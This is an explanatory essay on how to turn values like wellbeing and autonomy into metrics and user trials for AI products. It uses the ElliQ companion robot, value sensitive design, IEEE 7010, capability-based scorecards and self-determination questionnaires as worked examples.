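# Measuring whether a technology serves human values: from stated values to metrics and funded trials with users

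## What does it mean to measure whether a technology serves human values?

Companies that build AI systems and robots, and governments that buy or regulate them, often say that these products should serve human values. A value here is something people think is worth having or protecting, such as wellbeing, autonomy or privacy. Measuring whether a product serves a value means gathering evidence about what happens to the people who use it, and presenting that evidence in a form someone can act on, such as by buying or redesigning the product.

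Wellbeing and autonomy are awkward to measure because nobody can observe them directly, but social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring abstract and disputed things such as ideology, democracy and media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate generative AI (systems that produce text, images or speech) face the same kind of problem and should learn from social scientists' methods.

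Companion robots are a useful example because their makers promise to support users' wellbeing and autonomy. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics sells ElliQ, a tabletop robot that looks like a desk lamp beside a touch screen. It starts conversations, reminds people about medicines, suggests exercise and sets up video calls. The company's promotional site says ElliQ helps older adults stay independent at home and supports their physical, emotional and cognitive wellbeing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes one user, Anthony Niemiec of Beacon, New York, a widower who has lived with the robot for about four years and hears its greeting every morning.

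### From a value to a decision

Getting from a value such as "wellbeing" to a decision, such as whether to pay for a robot, takes several steps. An evaluator first picks a construct, a quality such as loneliness that researchers must infer because they can't observe it directly. The evaluator then chooses indicators, which are observations used as evidence about the construct, such as answers to a question. A metric is a rule that turns these indicators into a number. Finally, someone uses the number to decide. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) describe much the same sequence in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a Google DeepMind study, and warn that some information is inevitably lost along the way.

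*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports survey answers from people who had used the robot for at least thirty days. Some of the researchers work for Intuition Robotics.

The survey touched on health, mood and quality of life, but the publicity focused on loneliness, the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of what they need. Loneliness is a sensible thing to measure in people who live alone, but it leaves out most of wellbeing. A woman could feel less lonely while sleeping worse or giving up her garden, and a loneliness score would not show either change. The choice of what to measure is at least visible here, whereas Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often seem to go straight from a broad idea to a test. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in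 language models, use loose definitions of a stereotype. The online workers who helped to build them had to rely on their own ideas, and could disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. When evaluators write the definition down separately, people with no technical training (users, families, care workers) can dispute it before anyone builds a test.

The indicator was whether people agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. This is narrower than the construct, since a person can feel better in the robot's company and still be as short of human relationships as before. The robot also asked the questions itself, and people may have answered politely. Of the 278 users the researchers approached, 173 answered, and they had used the robot on more days than those who did not.

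The metric was the share who agreed or strongly agreed, which was 80%. A share of people doesn't show how much less lonely anyone felt, and it can change a good deal with the choice of cut-off. On quality of life, 74% of respondents chose "better" or "very much better", but including "somewhat better" raises the figure to 90%. Such figures can also become ambiguous when they are repeated. In 2023 New York State's Office for the Aging announced a 95% reduction in loneliness, a figure that Broadbent and colleagues attribute to a sample of 107 older adults. A regional news report, *NYS tests AI companionship program for seniors* (2023), repeated the figure in its headline, describing a robot that "reduces loneliness by 95%". Taken literally, this means that loneliness itself fell by 95%, which would be an astonishing result. If the figure is instead a share of people, like the 80% above, the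 average change could be small.

The last step is to use the measurement to make a decision. Washington State's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, began to reimburse the ElliQ robot in 2026. An official deciding whether to reimburse it needs to know what would have happened without the robot, or with a weekly human visitor for the same money. The survey had no comparison group, and its loneliness question could not have been put to one, because people without a robot cannot say how they feel when it is there. Broadbent and colleagues themselves call for randomised controlled trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the robot.

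Even with a perfect metric, the official would still have to make a value judgement. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) gives the example of a hospital buyer choosing between two systems for detecting diabetic eye disease. The systems differ in how often they miss the disease and how often they raise false alarms. Error rates alone can't determine which system is better, because someone has to decide how bad a late diagnosis is compared with needless treatment.

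### What counts as wellbeing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is ultimately good for a person. They have never agreed on what that is, and different accounts lead to different constructs, so a robot can do well on one and badly on another.

On the most familiar account, a life goes well when it is pleasant or when the person living it is satisfied. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistics offices, separates affect, a person's feelings at a particular time, from life evaluation, a reflective judgement about life as a whole. Someone might laugh with the robot every morning and still judge her life unsatisfying. An old worry about using pleasure as the sole measure comes from comparing eighty years of rich human life with the life of a barely sentient oyster, mildly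 pleasant and as long as you like. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster's lasted, though some accept that a long enough oyster life would be better.

Another account of wellbeing is based on functioning and purpose. The OECD guidelines call this eudaimonia, which covers whether people find what they do worthwhile and meaningful, feel competent and autonomous, and have a sense of growth. Because this makes autonomy part of wellbeing, a company that claims its robot improves both autonomy and wellbeing may be counting one improvement twice, depending on its questionnaire. The guidelines group affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia together as subjective wellbeing, which they treat as one component of a larger whole that also includes health, income, safety and social connections.

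The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, focuses on what is open to people rather than how they feel. *The capability approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) defines capabilities as the things people can do or be if they so choose, such as being well nourished or travelling, and functionings as the capabilities they have realised. Two women might both spend Sunday at home talking to the robot, one because she turned down an invitation to lunch and the other because she had no way of getting there. They might score the same on a mood questionnaire, but only the first had the capability to go to lunch.

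Sen also distrusted satisfaction because people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* notes. An old man who stopped expecting visitors years ago may report that he is content. Jenkins and Nericcio base their proposed "Human Impact Scorecard" for AI on the capability approach because they consider it broad enough to accommodate many reasonable views of a good life. That seems right, but evaluators still have to choose which capabilities go on the card. Jenkins and Nericcio would have them choose those that fit the goal of the field in which the system operates. A card made this way for a robot sold to relieve loneliness could easily omit privacy.

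### Three senses of autonomy

Autonomy is, if anything, less clearly defined. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 32 years of human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Only 58 explicitly defined autonomy or its near-synonym agency, and some of those definitions were vague or circular. In another 55, the meaning was unclear or inconsistent.

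Bennett and colleagues found that the papers use the word for several ideas, and three senses drawn from these are enough to judge the robot. The simplest is control over the device, meaning that the user can start, steer and stop it. A more demanding sense is that decisions are the user's own. She makes the choice herself, and the result fits her values and goals. Bennett and colleagues code these two elements separately, since an outcome can suit a person who had no say in it. The third sense is independence in daily life, such as shopping, getting about and living at home without another person's help. Work on ageing and accessibility, the largest group in the review, often uses the word this way.

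One product can increase one of these and reduce another. Reminders about medicines may let a woman with a failing memory stay in her own home for another year, which is a large gain in independence. If she cannot postpone or silence them, she has lost some control over a machine in her home. If her doctor drew up the plan and she just goes along with it, the plan is less her own. Broadbent and colleagues report that some users were surprised or annoyed when ElliQ started conversations several times a day. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such unprompted behaviour intrusive or patronising, or felt that it threatened their independence.

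The maker's own rules contain this tension. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include two Intuition Robotics employees, reproduces the company's code of ethics. Under the code, the robot's power to "drive human behavior change" should go towards the user's wellbeing, and the user's wishes should govern its unprompted suggestions "when possible". Accounts differ slightly on how this works. *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) reports the company's statement that even goals recommended by clinicians need the user's consent. According to *Building a companion*, once a user connects the robot to health professionals, those professionals set some of the goals, such as medication instructions. To learn whose decisions these are, an evaluator would have to find out what happens in actual homes.

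Consent may not settle the matter either. According to the code itself, users often trust and follow the robot's recommendations. If a woman adopts a goal because a robot companion she has grown fond of keeps suggesting it, reasonable people could disagree about whether the goal is hers. Twenty-four of the papers in the review deal with how technology shapes a person's values and goals.

How autonomous people feel can also differ from how autonomous they are. In experiments that Bennett and colleagues describe, researchers used electrical stimulation to move people's muscles before they could respond to an event themselves. People felt more strongly that they had acted when the stimulation came slightly later, but still before their own response. So a user's report that she feels in control is evidence about her experience, but an evaluator needs other evidence about how much control she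 has. Records of what a user can do are also insufficient on their own. ElliQ can estimate a score for independence in everyday activities from ordinary conversation, for example about a trip to the market. That score might rise while the user has less say over her own day, and an evaluator who averaged the different senses of autonomy into a single figure would miss this trade-off.

### Three layers of evaluation

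What an evaluator examines matters as much as the definition. Weidinger and colleagues divide the evaluation of AI systems into three layers on this basis. They wrote about the risks of generative AI but note that measuring benefits raises the same problem.

The capability layer (unrelated to Sen's capabilities) covers what the system and its parts can do. Much of this work uses model-only tests, which score a system's outputs without real users. For the companion robot, a tester might check whether it understands quiet speech, gives the right time for a pill and discloses that it is a machine. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works for them, which users it works badly for, and whether they come to rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. If robots became common,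 care services might cut home visits, which would affect even older people who never owned a robot. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the boundaries between them are gradual.

Weidinger and colleagues call capability testing "critical, but insufficient", and autonomy shows why. Suppose the robot asks, "Shall we call your daughter?" In one home, the user has told it to remind her to call because she forgets and regrets it. In another, the user has fallen out with her daughter and wants to be left alone. The robot's words are identical, but they help the first woman do what she wants and bother the second. The cases differ in each woman's goals, how easily she can refuse, and what she is able to do in the rest of her life, none of which is a property of the robot's output. Some effects also take months to appear, such as a habit of asking the robot before deciding anything.

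A test could also include the user's wishes and score whether the robot respects them. Such a test is worth running, but it shows whether the robot follows a wish that the test's designer wrote down, not whether a real person has more control over her own life. Model-only tests are probably most useful for exposing faults. For example, a robot that ignores the word "stop" takes control away from anyone who wants it to stop, and we don't need a trial to establish that.

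Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2023 and found that evaluations beyond the capability layer were rare and that coverage of harms to human autonomy was especially limited. Model-only testing has since moved closer to these questions. For example, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) turns expert views about AI's effects on people into metrics of a system's behaviour. Evidence at the human interaction layer still has to come from people. The most direct way to get it is a user trial, a planned study in which people use the system and researchers measure its effects on them. For the companion robot, researchers would need to place it in the homes of people who live alone, follow them for months alongside similar people without one, and find someone to fund the work.

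## How is a stated value turned into a metric?

Anyone running such a trial must first decide what to measure, and the word "autonomy" alone gives them little guidance. The best-developed methods for turning such a word into something people can check come from design for values, a family of approaches to building moral values into a product from the start. One of the earliest, value sensitive design, grew out of work on human-computer interaction by Batya Friedman and colleagues from the 1980s on. It combines conceptual work on what a value means, empirical work with the people a product affects, and technical work on the product's features.

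### From values to design requirements

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes the values hierarchy, a three-level tool he first proposed in 2013. Values, such as animal welfare, are at the top. Norms are in the middle and state what it means to respect or pursue a value in a particular setting. Design requirements are at the bottom and are specific enough for an engineer to check. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of one of his lectures, retells his example of housing for laying hens. Animal welfare is the value, and one norm is that each hen should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

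Moving down the hierarchy takes two kinds of work. Conceptualisation means clarifying what a value is in general, largely apart from any setting. Specification means translating it into norms and requirements for one setting. Van de Poel shows how much depends on conceptualisation with the example of a health app that should protect privacy. A company could truthfully call the app private under any of three conceptions, but each requires a different design. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete them after a while. If it means control, users need a way to choose who sees what, and to change their minds later. If it means that information goes only where people find it fitting, such as to their doctor but not their employer, the designers have to establish those expectations before they build anything.

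Van de Poel's hierarchy has no level for choosing how to understand a value, and the Delft account includes an argument for adding one. This choice affects what gets specified and measured. For example, someone who thinks animal welfare means meeting the needs hens have in natural conditions will specify space and nests. Someone who thinks it means how hens feel might measure stress instead, and could find a stressed hen in a cage that meets all the space and nest requirements.

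The phrase "for the sake of" connects the levels. A farmer provides floor area for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of welfare. Designers can also work upwards, asking what an existing feature is for, and so uncover values that nobody wrote down. As *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) notes, the phrase covers several more specific relations. A nest might be a means of keeping a hen calm, or having one might be part of a good life for a hen. If the nest is only a means, a study finding that hens with nests are no calmer counts against providing one.

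None of these steps is a deduction, so a person can accept the premises and reject the conclusion. For example, someone can care about animal welfare, agree that hens need enough space, and still think that 450 square centimetres, about three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, is far too little. Setting a figure also requires knowledge about hens and a judgement about how much space is enough.

Some specifications are still better than others. A norm should be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. A requirement should make the norm more specific about where it applies, what the goal is or which actions will achieve it. In Van de Poel's lecture slides, also titled *Design for values*, the overall test is whether meeting the requirements counts as an instance of respecting the value. At the Delft lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be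 designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important, but said his approach did not cover it.

People who build thermometers also make choices, but they can rely on well-tested theories that connect temperature to the expansion of mercury, and they can detect a bad thermometer by comparing it with other instruments. No such body of theory connects welfare to floor area. A floor-area figure need not be arbitrary, since engineers and others can agree on one for good reasons and record it in a technical standard, but it will always contain a value judgement.

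A requirement also needs a rule for counting before it becomes a metric. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), on software that chooses what people see online, calls the move from value to metric "operationalizing" and notes that the people who define the metrics have considerable influence over what the system does. Jenkins and Nericcio found little research in value sensitive design that uses quantifiable methods. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) tries to fill this gap with a hierarchy of norms that evaluators can reuse across products and score by questionnaire or automatic test. Reuse should make evaluation take less work, but it also applies one team's judgements in settings that the team never saw.

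### Autonomy in a companion robot

Suppose the maker of a companion robot wants to show that its product respects autonomy. The design team first chooses a conception of autonomy, in this case that the user's decisions should be her own. It then needs norms. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide to value sensitive design from a European smart-farming project, derives two from autonomy that suit a robot: support the user's ability to choose, and avoid steering her decisions. The team might then write two requirements under each norm and a metric for each requirement.

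| Norm | Design requirement | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Support the user's choices | Every suggestion comes with an alternative and the option of doing nothing | Share of suggestions that include both |
| Support the user's choices | The user can postpone or silence any reminder with one spoken request | Share of these requests that the robot obeys first time |
| Refrain from steering | After a refusal, the robot does not repeat the suggestion that day | Repeated suggestions per 100 refusals |
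| Refrain from steering | The robot pursues a health goal only with the user's consent, renewed every three months | Share of active goals with current consent |

An engineer could calculate all four from the robot's logs. Suppose an 84-year-old woman's doctor has set her the goal of walking every morning, but she would rather be in her garden. She consents when the robot asks, because she assumes the doctor will hear about it if she refuses. Each morning the robot offers her a walk, some stretching or nothing, and she chooses the walk.

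The robot's suggestions to her all include alternatives, and her consent is up to date. She never refuses a suggestion or silences a reminder, so the robot has no refusal to override and no request to disobey. The company can report a clean record even though she spends her mornings on something she did not really choose. Logs like these do not distinguish users who have given up objecting from users who have no objections.

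The metrics can also fail in the other direction. Another woman might ask the robot to keep reminding her to take her tablets, however often she says "later". Each repeated reminder would count against the robot, even though it is following her decision.

The team's requirements are appropriate but not sufficient, because they cover only the robot's conduct, which is not why the first woman said yes. Requiring the robot to explain who will learn of a refusal would help her, but someone else would have a different reason for saying yes. Van de Poel, a leading advocate of these approaches, admits that there are currently no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. He also finds few good examples of the approaches being applied to several values from the start of a design process to the end, with a systematic evaluation of the result. For now, the hierarchy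 seems more useful as a record of choices that other people can dispute than as evidence that a product serves a value.

### Two procedures that end in metrics

The robot's four metrics describe the robot, but other procedures produce metrics about people's lives. IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards, published one such procedure in May 2020 as IEEE 7010, a voluntary "recommended practice" for assessing how AI systems affect wellbeing. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who were members of the group that wrote the practice, describe it in their paper *IEEE 7010*.

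The assessment has five activities. An organisation first asks what its system is for, who will use it, including unintended users, and who else it might affect. It puts similar questions to those people in interviews and focus groups. Second, it builds a dashboard of indicators, noting where each came from and why it was chosen. Third, it collects data from users and from statistically similar people, both before the users start using the system and again over time. Fourth, it analyses the data and uses the results to improve the system. Finally, it repeats the process, refining the dashboard as it learns.

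The indicators belong to twelve domains: affect, community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work. In an example from *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), a developer uses them to identify first the environment as a concern and then more air pollution as a specific possible impact. Applying the list to the companion robot would raise questions that a survey about loneliness leaves out, such as what happens to the jobs of home-care staff (work) and whether the neighbours still call (community).

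The standard takes its indicators from established, validated measures of wellbeing, and Schiff and colleagues consider this one of its hallmarks. But some of these measures track whole countries, and an organisation may have to adapt them to a few hundred users, which weakens the case for relying on the earlier validation. Schiff and colleagues concede that it is hard to attribute a change in wellbeing to one product, but they think organisations should improve their assessments rather than give up on them.

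There is little public evidence of how well any of this works. In 2020 Schiff and colleagues wrote that there were no examples or case studies of the standard's use yet, so they illustrated it with hypothetical cases about self-driving cars and healthcare robots. IEEE's official entry for the standard (2020) lists it as active but shows no current projects for its working group. The successor effort is IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, which extends the subject from human wellbeing to the social, institutional and ecological conditions that sustain it. As of mid-2026 the initiative was promising guidelines, recommended indicators and proposals for extending IEEE 7010, and inviting people to join pilot projects. Its page named no finished metric and no assessed product. Companies may have used the standard privately without publishing the results.

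Jenkins and Nericcio designed their Human Impact Scorecard so that a non-expert could apply it within a few hours. It starts from twelve capabilities. Eleven, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, are adapted from Nussbaum and Sen, and Jenkins and Nericcio added the twelfth, a healthy natural environment. The evaluator selects the capabilities that fit the goal of the system's field, then finds an established metric for each.

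For the hospital buyer choosing between two systems that detect diabetic eye disease, the goal is health, and the relevant capabilities are a full life and bodily health. The metrics are treatment success and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. The card also counts staff time. In Jenkins and Nericcio's invented figures, a missed case loses two QALYs, lowers treatment success by 12% and takes six hours of staff time, while a false alarm takes three hours. These figures are the same for both vendors, so to compare the systems the buyer still has to multiply them by how often each system makes each mistake. The card does let the buyer state how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

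Capabilities are harder to measure than the example suggests, because most available metrics record what people do or feel, not what they could do if they chose. Jenkins and Nericcio work around this by treating a fall in how often people do something as a sign that the capability has shrunk. This inference is plausible for a large population, but it would be wrong for one woman who stayed at home because she turned down a lunch invitation.

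### Whose values count?

The robot owner's daughter might want medicine reminders that her mother cannot silence, while the mother wants an off switch. Both would say they care about autonomy, but the daughter would mean independence and the mother would mean control. According to the Delft account, van de Poel suggests using his hierarchy to map such disagreements and find out whether people differ over what a value means, or over a norm, a requirement or a trade-off. Here they differ over what autonomy means, so redesigning the snooze function won't settle the argument.

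A map of the disagreement doesn't show whose view should prevail. In his slides, Van de Poel considers five sources of values and finds each inadequate alone. Designers have blind spots, and their products affect other people. The people affected may disagree with one another or overlook something important. Moral theories conflict. An official list, such as the one from the European Union's expert group on AI, might reflect a real consensus but is often too general for a particular product. An AI system that learned values from people would still need an assumption about which of those values matter morally. He suggests combining all five sources, which is sensible but leaves open what to do when they disagree.

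Asking users what they need or want has known gaps. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) observes that many people do not recognise the loss of privacy as a need, so a team that asks only about needs can miss it. Some people also want things that nobody has good reason to value, such as treating others worse because of their race. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that evaluators should take a position on what can count as a value, instead of accepting every stated preference as equally valid. Part of its reasoning is that some preferences come from social pressure, as with the woman who walks to please her doctor.

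When experts question what people say they value, they risk imposing values that those people have good reasons to reject. Van de Poel replies that such questioning doesn't put designers in charge, because everyone involved can do it together. That takes time and money. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, about applying a set of values for responsible use of data, describes inviting every interest group as labour-intensive and offers a cheaper alternative, in which a smaller group does the work and keeps a record that lets it account for its decisions. Such a group would benefit from including people with different moral outlooks, since *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) found in an empirical study that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology.

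For a home robot, it seems reasonable to let outsiders add a value that users have not mentioned, such as privacy, while users' own views count most in deciding what autonomy means in their home. The mother would then get her off switch, unless her memory is so poor that she no longer knows what she is switching off.

### When values conflict

People who agree about values can still find that no design fully serves every value. Making a car lighter saves fuel but makes it harder to include some safety features. One response is to score each option on each value, weight the scores and add them up. Van de Poel's slides give an example with two values, privacy and explainability (how well people can understand a system's output).

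| Design | Privacy (weight 3) | Explainability (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 |

Design A wins. If the team raises the weight on explainability from 2 to 2.5, C wins by 18.5 to 17.5. B, the balanced design, cannot win with any positive weights. But if the team drops the weights and instead requires a score of at least 3 on each value, which is called satisficing, only B passes. The choice of method can therefore determine the result, and it is a choice about values even though it looks technical. According to the slides, totals also depend on the measurement scale, and some values may have no common scale at all. Thresholds have problems too, because someone must set them and several designs or none may pass.

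Another approach is to redefine the values. Defining privacy as collecting no personal data may rule out the data needed to explain a decision, but the conflict may disappear if privacy means collecting data only with consent. A team that redefines values too freely can end up with one that rules nothing out. Designers can also look for a new product that avoids the conflict. For the reminders, the robot might let the mother decide in advance how insistent it should be about each medicine. She might accept this because she made the rule, and her daughter might accept it because the tablets get taken. Van de Poel, borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, calls this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. He prefers it to bargaining, which tends to favour whoever has more power.

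Jenkins and Nericcio put the results side by side and leave formal weighting outside their project, but someone still has to weigh them. In another invented case, a security official compares two facial recognition systems. One saves 2.1 QALYs and scores 7 out of 10 for discomfort about privacy, while the other saves 1.7 QALYs and scores 3. Jenkins and Nericcio call the extra health gain marginal and the added discomfort much greater. But the 0.4 QALY difference is nearly five months of healthy life, and some people would accept a lot of discomfort for that. Keeping the results separate at least lets readers notice the judgement and disagree with it.

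### When the metric takes over

In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) raises a different worry, about what happens to people once they have a metric. Value capture, as he defines it, begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. They take a simplified version, often a number, from their surroundings without adapting it, and it comes to dominate their decisions. He tells of a couple who spoiled a European holiday with friends by skipping the opera and cancelling dinners because they had not reached the step targets on their Fitbits.

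Nguyen's main case is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal career, because schools had different missions. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that most applicants came to care about the rankings directly, and that most schools dropped distinctive missions that lowered their rank, such as serving poor local communities. The schools could have been responding to incentives without any change in what they valued, so Nguyen relies more on the evidence about applicants.

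People can also keep talking about a value while using only a metric to judge whether it is met. Managers of a care agency might still speak sincerely about autonomy but judge every home by its share of up-to-date consents. They would then count the woman who walks each morning as a success.

Nguyen thinks choosing better metrics won't work, because large institutions need measures that strangers can collect in the same way everywhere and then add up, and such measures have to leave out context. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. English land was once measured in hides, and a hide was enough land to support a family. Its size varied with the soil and the weather, so only local people could judge it. An acre is the same size everywhere, so officials far away can use it, but they can't work out from the acreage alone whether a family can live on the land. In the robot example,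 "minutes walked" is like the acre, and "did she spend the morning as she wanted?" is closer to the hide.

Nguyen's argument is a good one against adopting such metrics as personal values, but a weaker one against using them as evidence. He exempts people who treat a metric as a stand-in, check it now and then against what they really care about, and drop it if it fails. His examples are also mostly scores that people see all the time or that affect their standing. Users have little reason to chase a high score on a questionnaire that researchers hand out twice in a trial, although a company that uses the result to sell robots has more. Without metrics, a health programme could pay for useless robots for years. Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, made the general point to Nguyen in an interview that the forum post *Metrics* summarises: people without metrics often don't know whether their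 work is achieving anything.

Nguyen adds in *Objectivity Laundering* that metrics hide that anyone made a choice. Publishing the values hierarchy alongside the number would help, since readers could see which conception of autonomy the team picked and what it left out. The team would also need to go back to some users from time to time and check the number against their lives, for example by asking the 84-year-old why she walks every morning.

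## Which instruments measure wellbeing and autonomy, and how good are they?

An evaluator who wants to check whether a metric reflects people's lives can usually use an existing questionnaire. Psychologists have spent decades developing and testing questionnaires about wellbeing and loneliness. Those about how a technology affects autonomy are newer and have weaker evidence to support them.

### What the questionnaires ask

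| Instrument | What it asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single life satisfaction question | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" | One answer from 0 to 10 |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Agreement with five statements about life as a whole | Usually 1 to 7 each, total 5 to 35 |
| Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale | How often 14 positive statements were true in the last two weeks | 1 to 5 each, total 14 to 70 |
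| UCLA Loneliness Scale, three-item version | How often the person lacks companionship, feels left out or feels isolated | Usually 1 to 3 each, total 3 to 9 |
| Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale | Whether life meets or thwarts the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness | A separate score for each need |

The single question is close to one that Britain's Office for National Statistics asks. *Bikeability cycle training*, a study of cycling lessons and young people's wellbeing, analysed the answers separately because they might be useful in economics. *Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) calls the Satisfaction With Life Scale by far the most widely used measure of life satisfaction. One drawback for a trial of a companion robot is that two of the scale's five statements concern the past, so the robot has little scope to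 change those answers.

The Warwick-Edinburgh scale probably suits a trial better, because its questions are about a recent period. They cover feeling ("I've been feeling relaxed") and functioning ("I've had energy to spare"), but none is directly about distress. A seven-item version is also available. *Self-directed versus peer-supported digital self-management programmes for mental and sexual wellbeing*, the plan for a trial with people who have had brain injuries, schedules it three times during an online course so that researchers can step in if someone's score suddenly drops.

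Loneliness scales come in several versions, so readers need to know which one a study used. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, adapted the three-item version to cover the previous two weeks. *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025), a study of university students, used a short form with answers from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often"), and its totals are not comparable with those from the first study.

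Some researchers combine several aspects of wellbeing into one score to save participants' time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of chatbot users, used one question each on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging, and averaged the six. But if a user became one point less lonely and scored one point lower on social support, the average would stay the same.

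### Three needs and six spheres

The needs in the last row of the table come from self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) defines autonomy as acting willingly and in line with one's own goals and values. Competence is feeling able and effective, and relatedness is feeling connected to other people. Under this definition of autonomy, a woman who gladly lets a robot plan her day is acting autonomously, even though she has given up some control and independence.

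Peters and colleagues argue that the three needs are safe targets for designers because nobody can have too much of them. This seems true of the needs themselves, but less true of the feelings that a questionnaire records. People can feel too competent, for example, if they feel perfectly competent while copying a chatbot's mistakes onto their tax forms.

Their METUX model (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) divides a technology's effects into six spheres, because a product can meet a need in one and thwart it in another. Most spheres have their own questionnaire, called TENS (Technology-based Experience of Need Satisfaction). Applied to a companion robot, the model looks like this:

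| Sphere | A question about the robot | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Did she want it, or did her daughter press it on her? | ACTA |
| Interface | Can she easily get it to do what she wants? | TENS-Interface |
| Task | Does making a video call leave her feeling capable? | TENS-Task |
| Behaviour | Does she keep in touch with her family more willingly? | TENS-Behavior |
| Life | Does her life as a whole feel more her own? | TENS-Life |
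| Society | What happens to people who never use one? | Population surveys |

The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Autonomy and Competence in Technology Adoption Questionnaire (ACTA)* lists twelve possible reasons for starting to use a technology. Six are the person's own, such as expecting it to be fun or to help with something important. The other six involve pressure, such as "Other people want me to use it." Evaluators can subtract the average rating for pressure from the average for the person's own reasons. Someone who averages 3 for their own reasons and 5 for pressure scores −2, which is worth knowing before interpreting their later answers. Two further questions cover whether the person expects to be able to use the technology.

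In 2018 the developers tried the questionnaires on 400 people, 100 for each of four technologies: Facebook, Google Docs, a music streaming service and a fitness band. The average correlation between autonomy at the interface and autonomy in life was 0.61, which means the two scores shared a little over a third of their variation. The developers concluded that the spheres are related but distinct. But autonomy at the interface correlated less with autonomy in the task (0.52) than with autonomy in life, which is odd if effects spread outwards from one sphere to the next. Each person also answered every question about the same product, so a general liking for it could have raised all the correlations.

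The same three researchers and a fourth published a larger validation in 2023, covering Facebook, TikTok and two online learning platforms, Blackboard and Moodle. They report 1,521 participants in total, but the final samples of their two studies, 353 and 1,221, add up to 1,574. They added the behaviour questionnaire, cut the four TENS questionnaires from 116 questions to 66, and began scoring satisfaction and frustration of each need separately. Each score is the average of answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The interface questionnaire leaves out relatedness because buttons and menus seldom connect people to each other.

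The results mostly fitted the theory. Feeling competent with the interface correlated at 0.76 with a standard usability questionnaire, while feeling competent in the other spheres correlated at less than 0.6. People rated the two social media apps higher for relatedness and the two learning platforms higher for competence. But the participants were current users with an average age of about 28, and the researchers did not measure the technologies' effects on wellbeing. They advise checking the scales again for each new technology, so a robot used by people in their eighties would need a new validation study.

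Researchers can use the questionnaires in the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *METUX Scales* for academic work without permission, but companies have to ask. A trial cannot rely on these questionnaires alone, because an item such as "using the technology has made me feel a greater sense of belonging" requires users to judge what caused a feeling. Like the loneliness question in the ElliQ survey, it would also make no sense to a comparison group. Peters and colleagues also suggest giving people a general wellbeing or needs questionnaire before and after use, which both groups in a trial could answer.

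### Satisfied at the interface, frustrated in life

A man who talks to a chatbot every evening could score 6 out of 7 for autonomy satisfaction at the interface, because he picks its voice and the topics, and it stops when he tells it to. But if he stays up until two most nights and has dropped out of his choir, he could also score 6 for autonomy frustration in life and strongly agree with a TENS-Life item about spending more time on the technology than he feels he should.

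An evaluator who wants a single autonomy score could flip the frustration score so that higher is better, which turns the 6 into a 2. The average of 6 and 2 is 4, the midpoint of the scale. Someone with no strong feelings about the chatbot would also score 4.

Peters and colleagues use the term over-engagement for when a product is so satisfying to use that it crowds out other activities, which can leave the person feeling less able to live by their own values. In the 2023 validation, 9% of TikTok users showed this pattern, scoring above the midpoint for both autonomy satisfaction at the interface and autonomy frustration in life, compared with 5% of Facebook users, 5% of Blackboard users and 3% of Moodle users.

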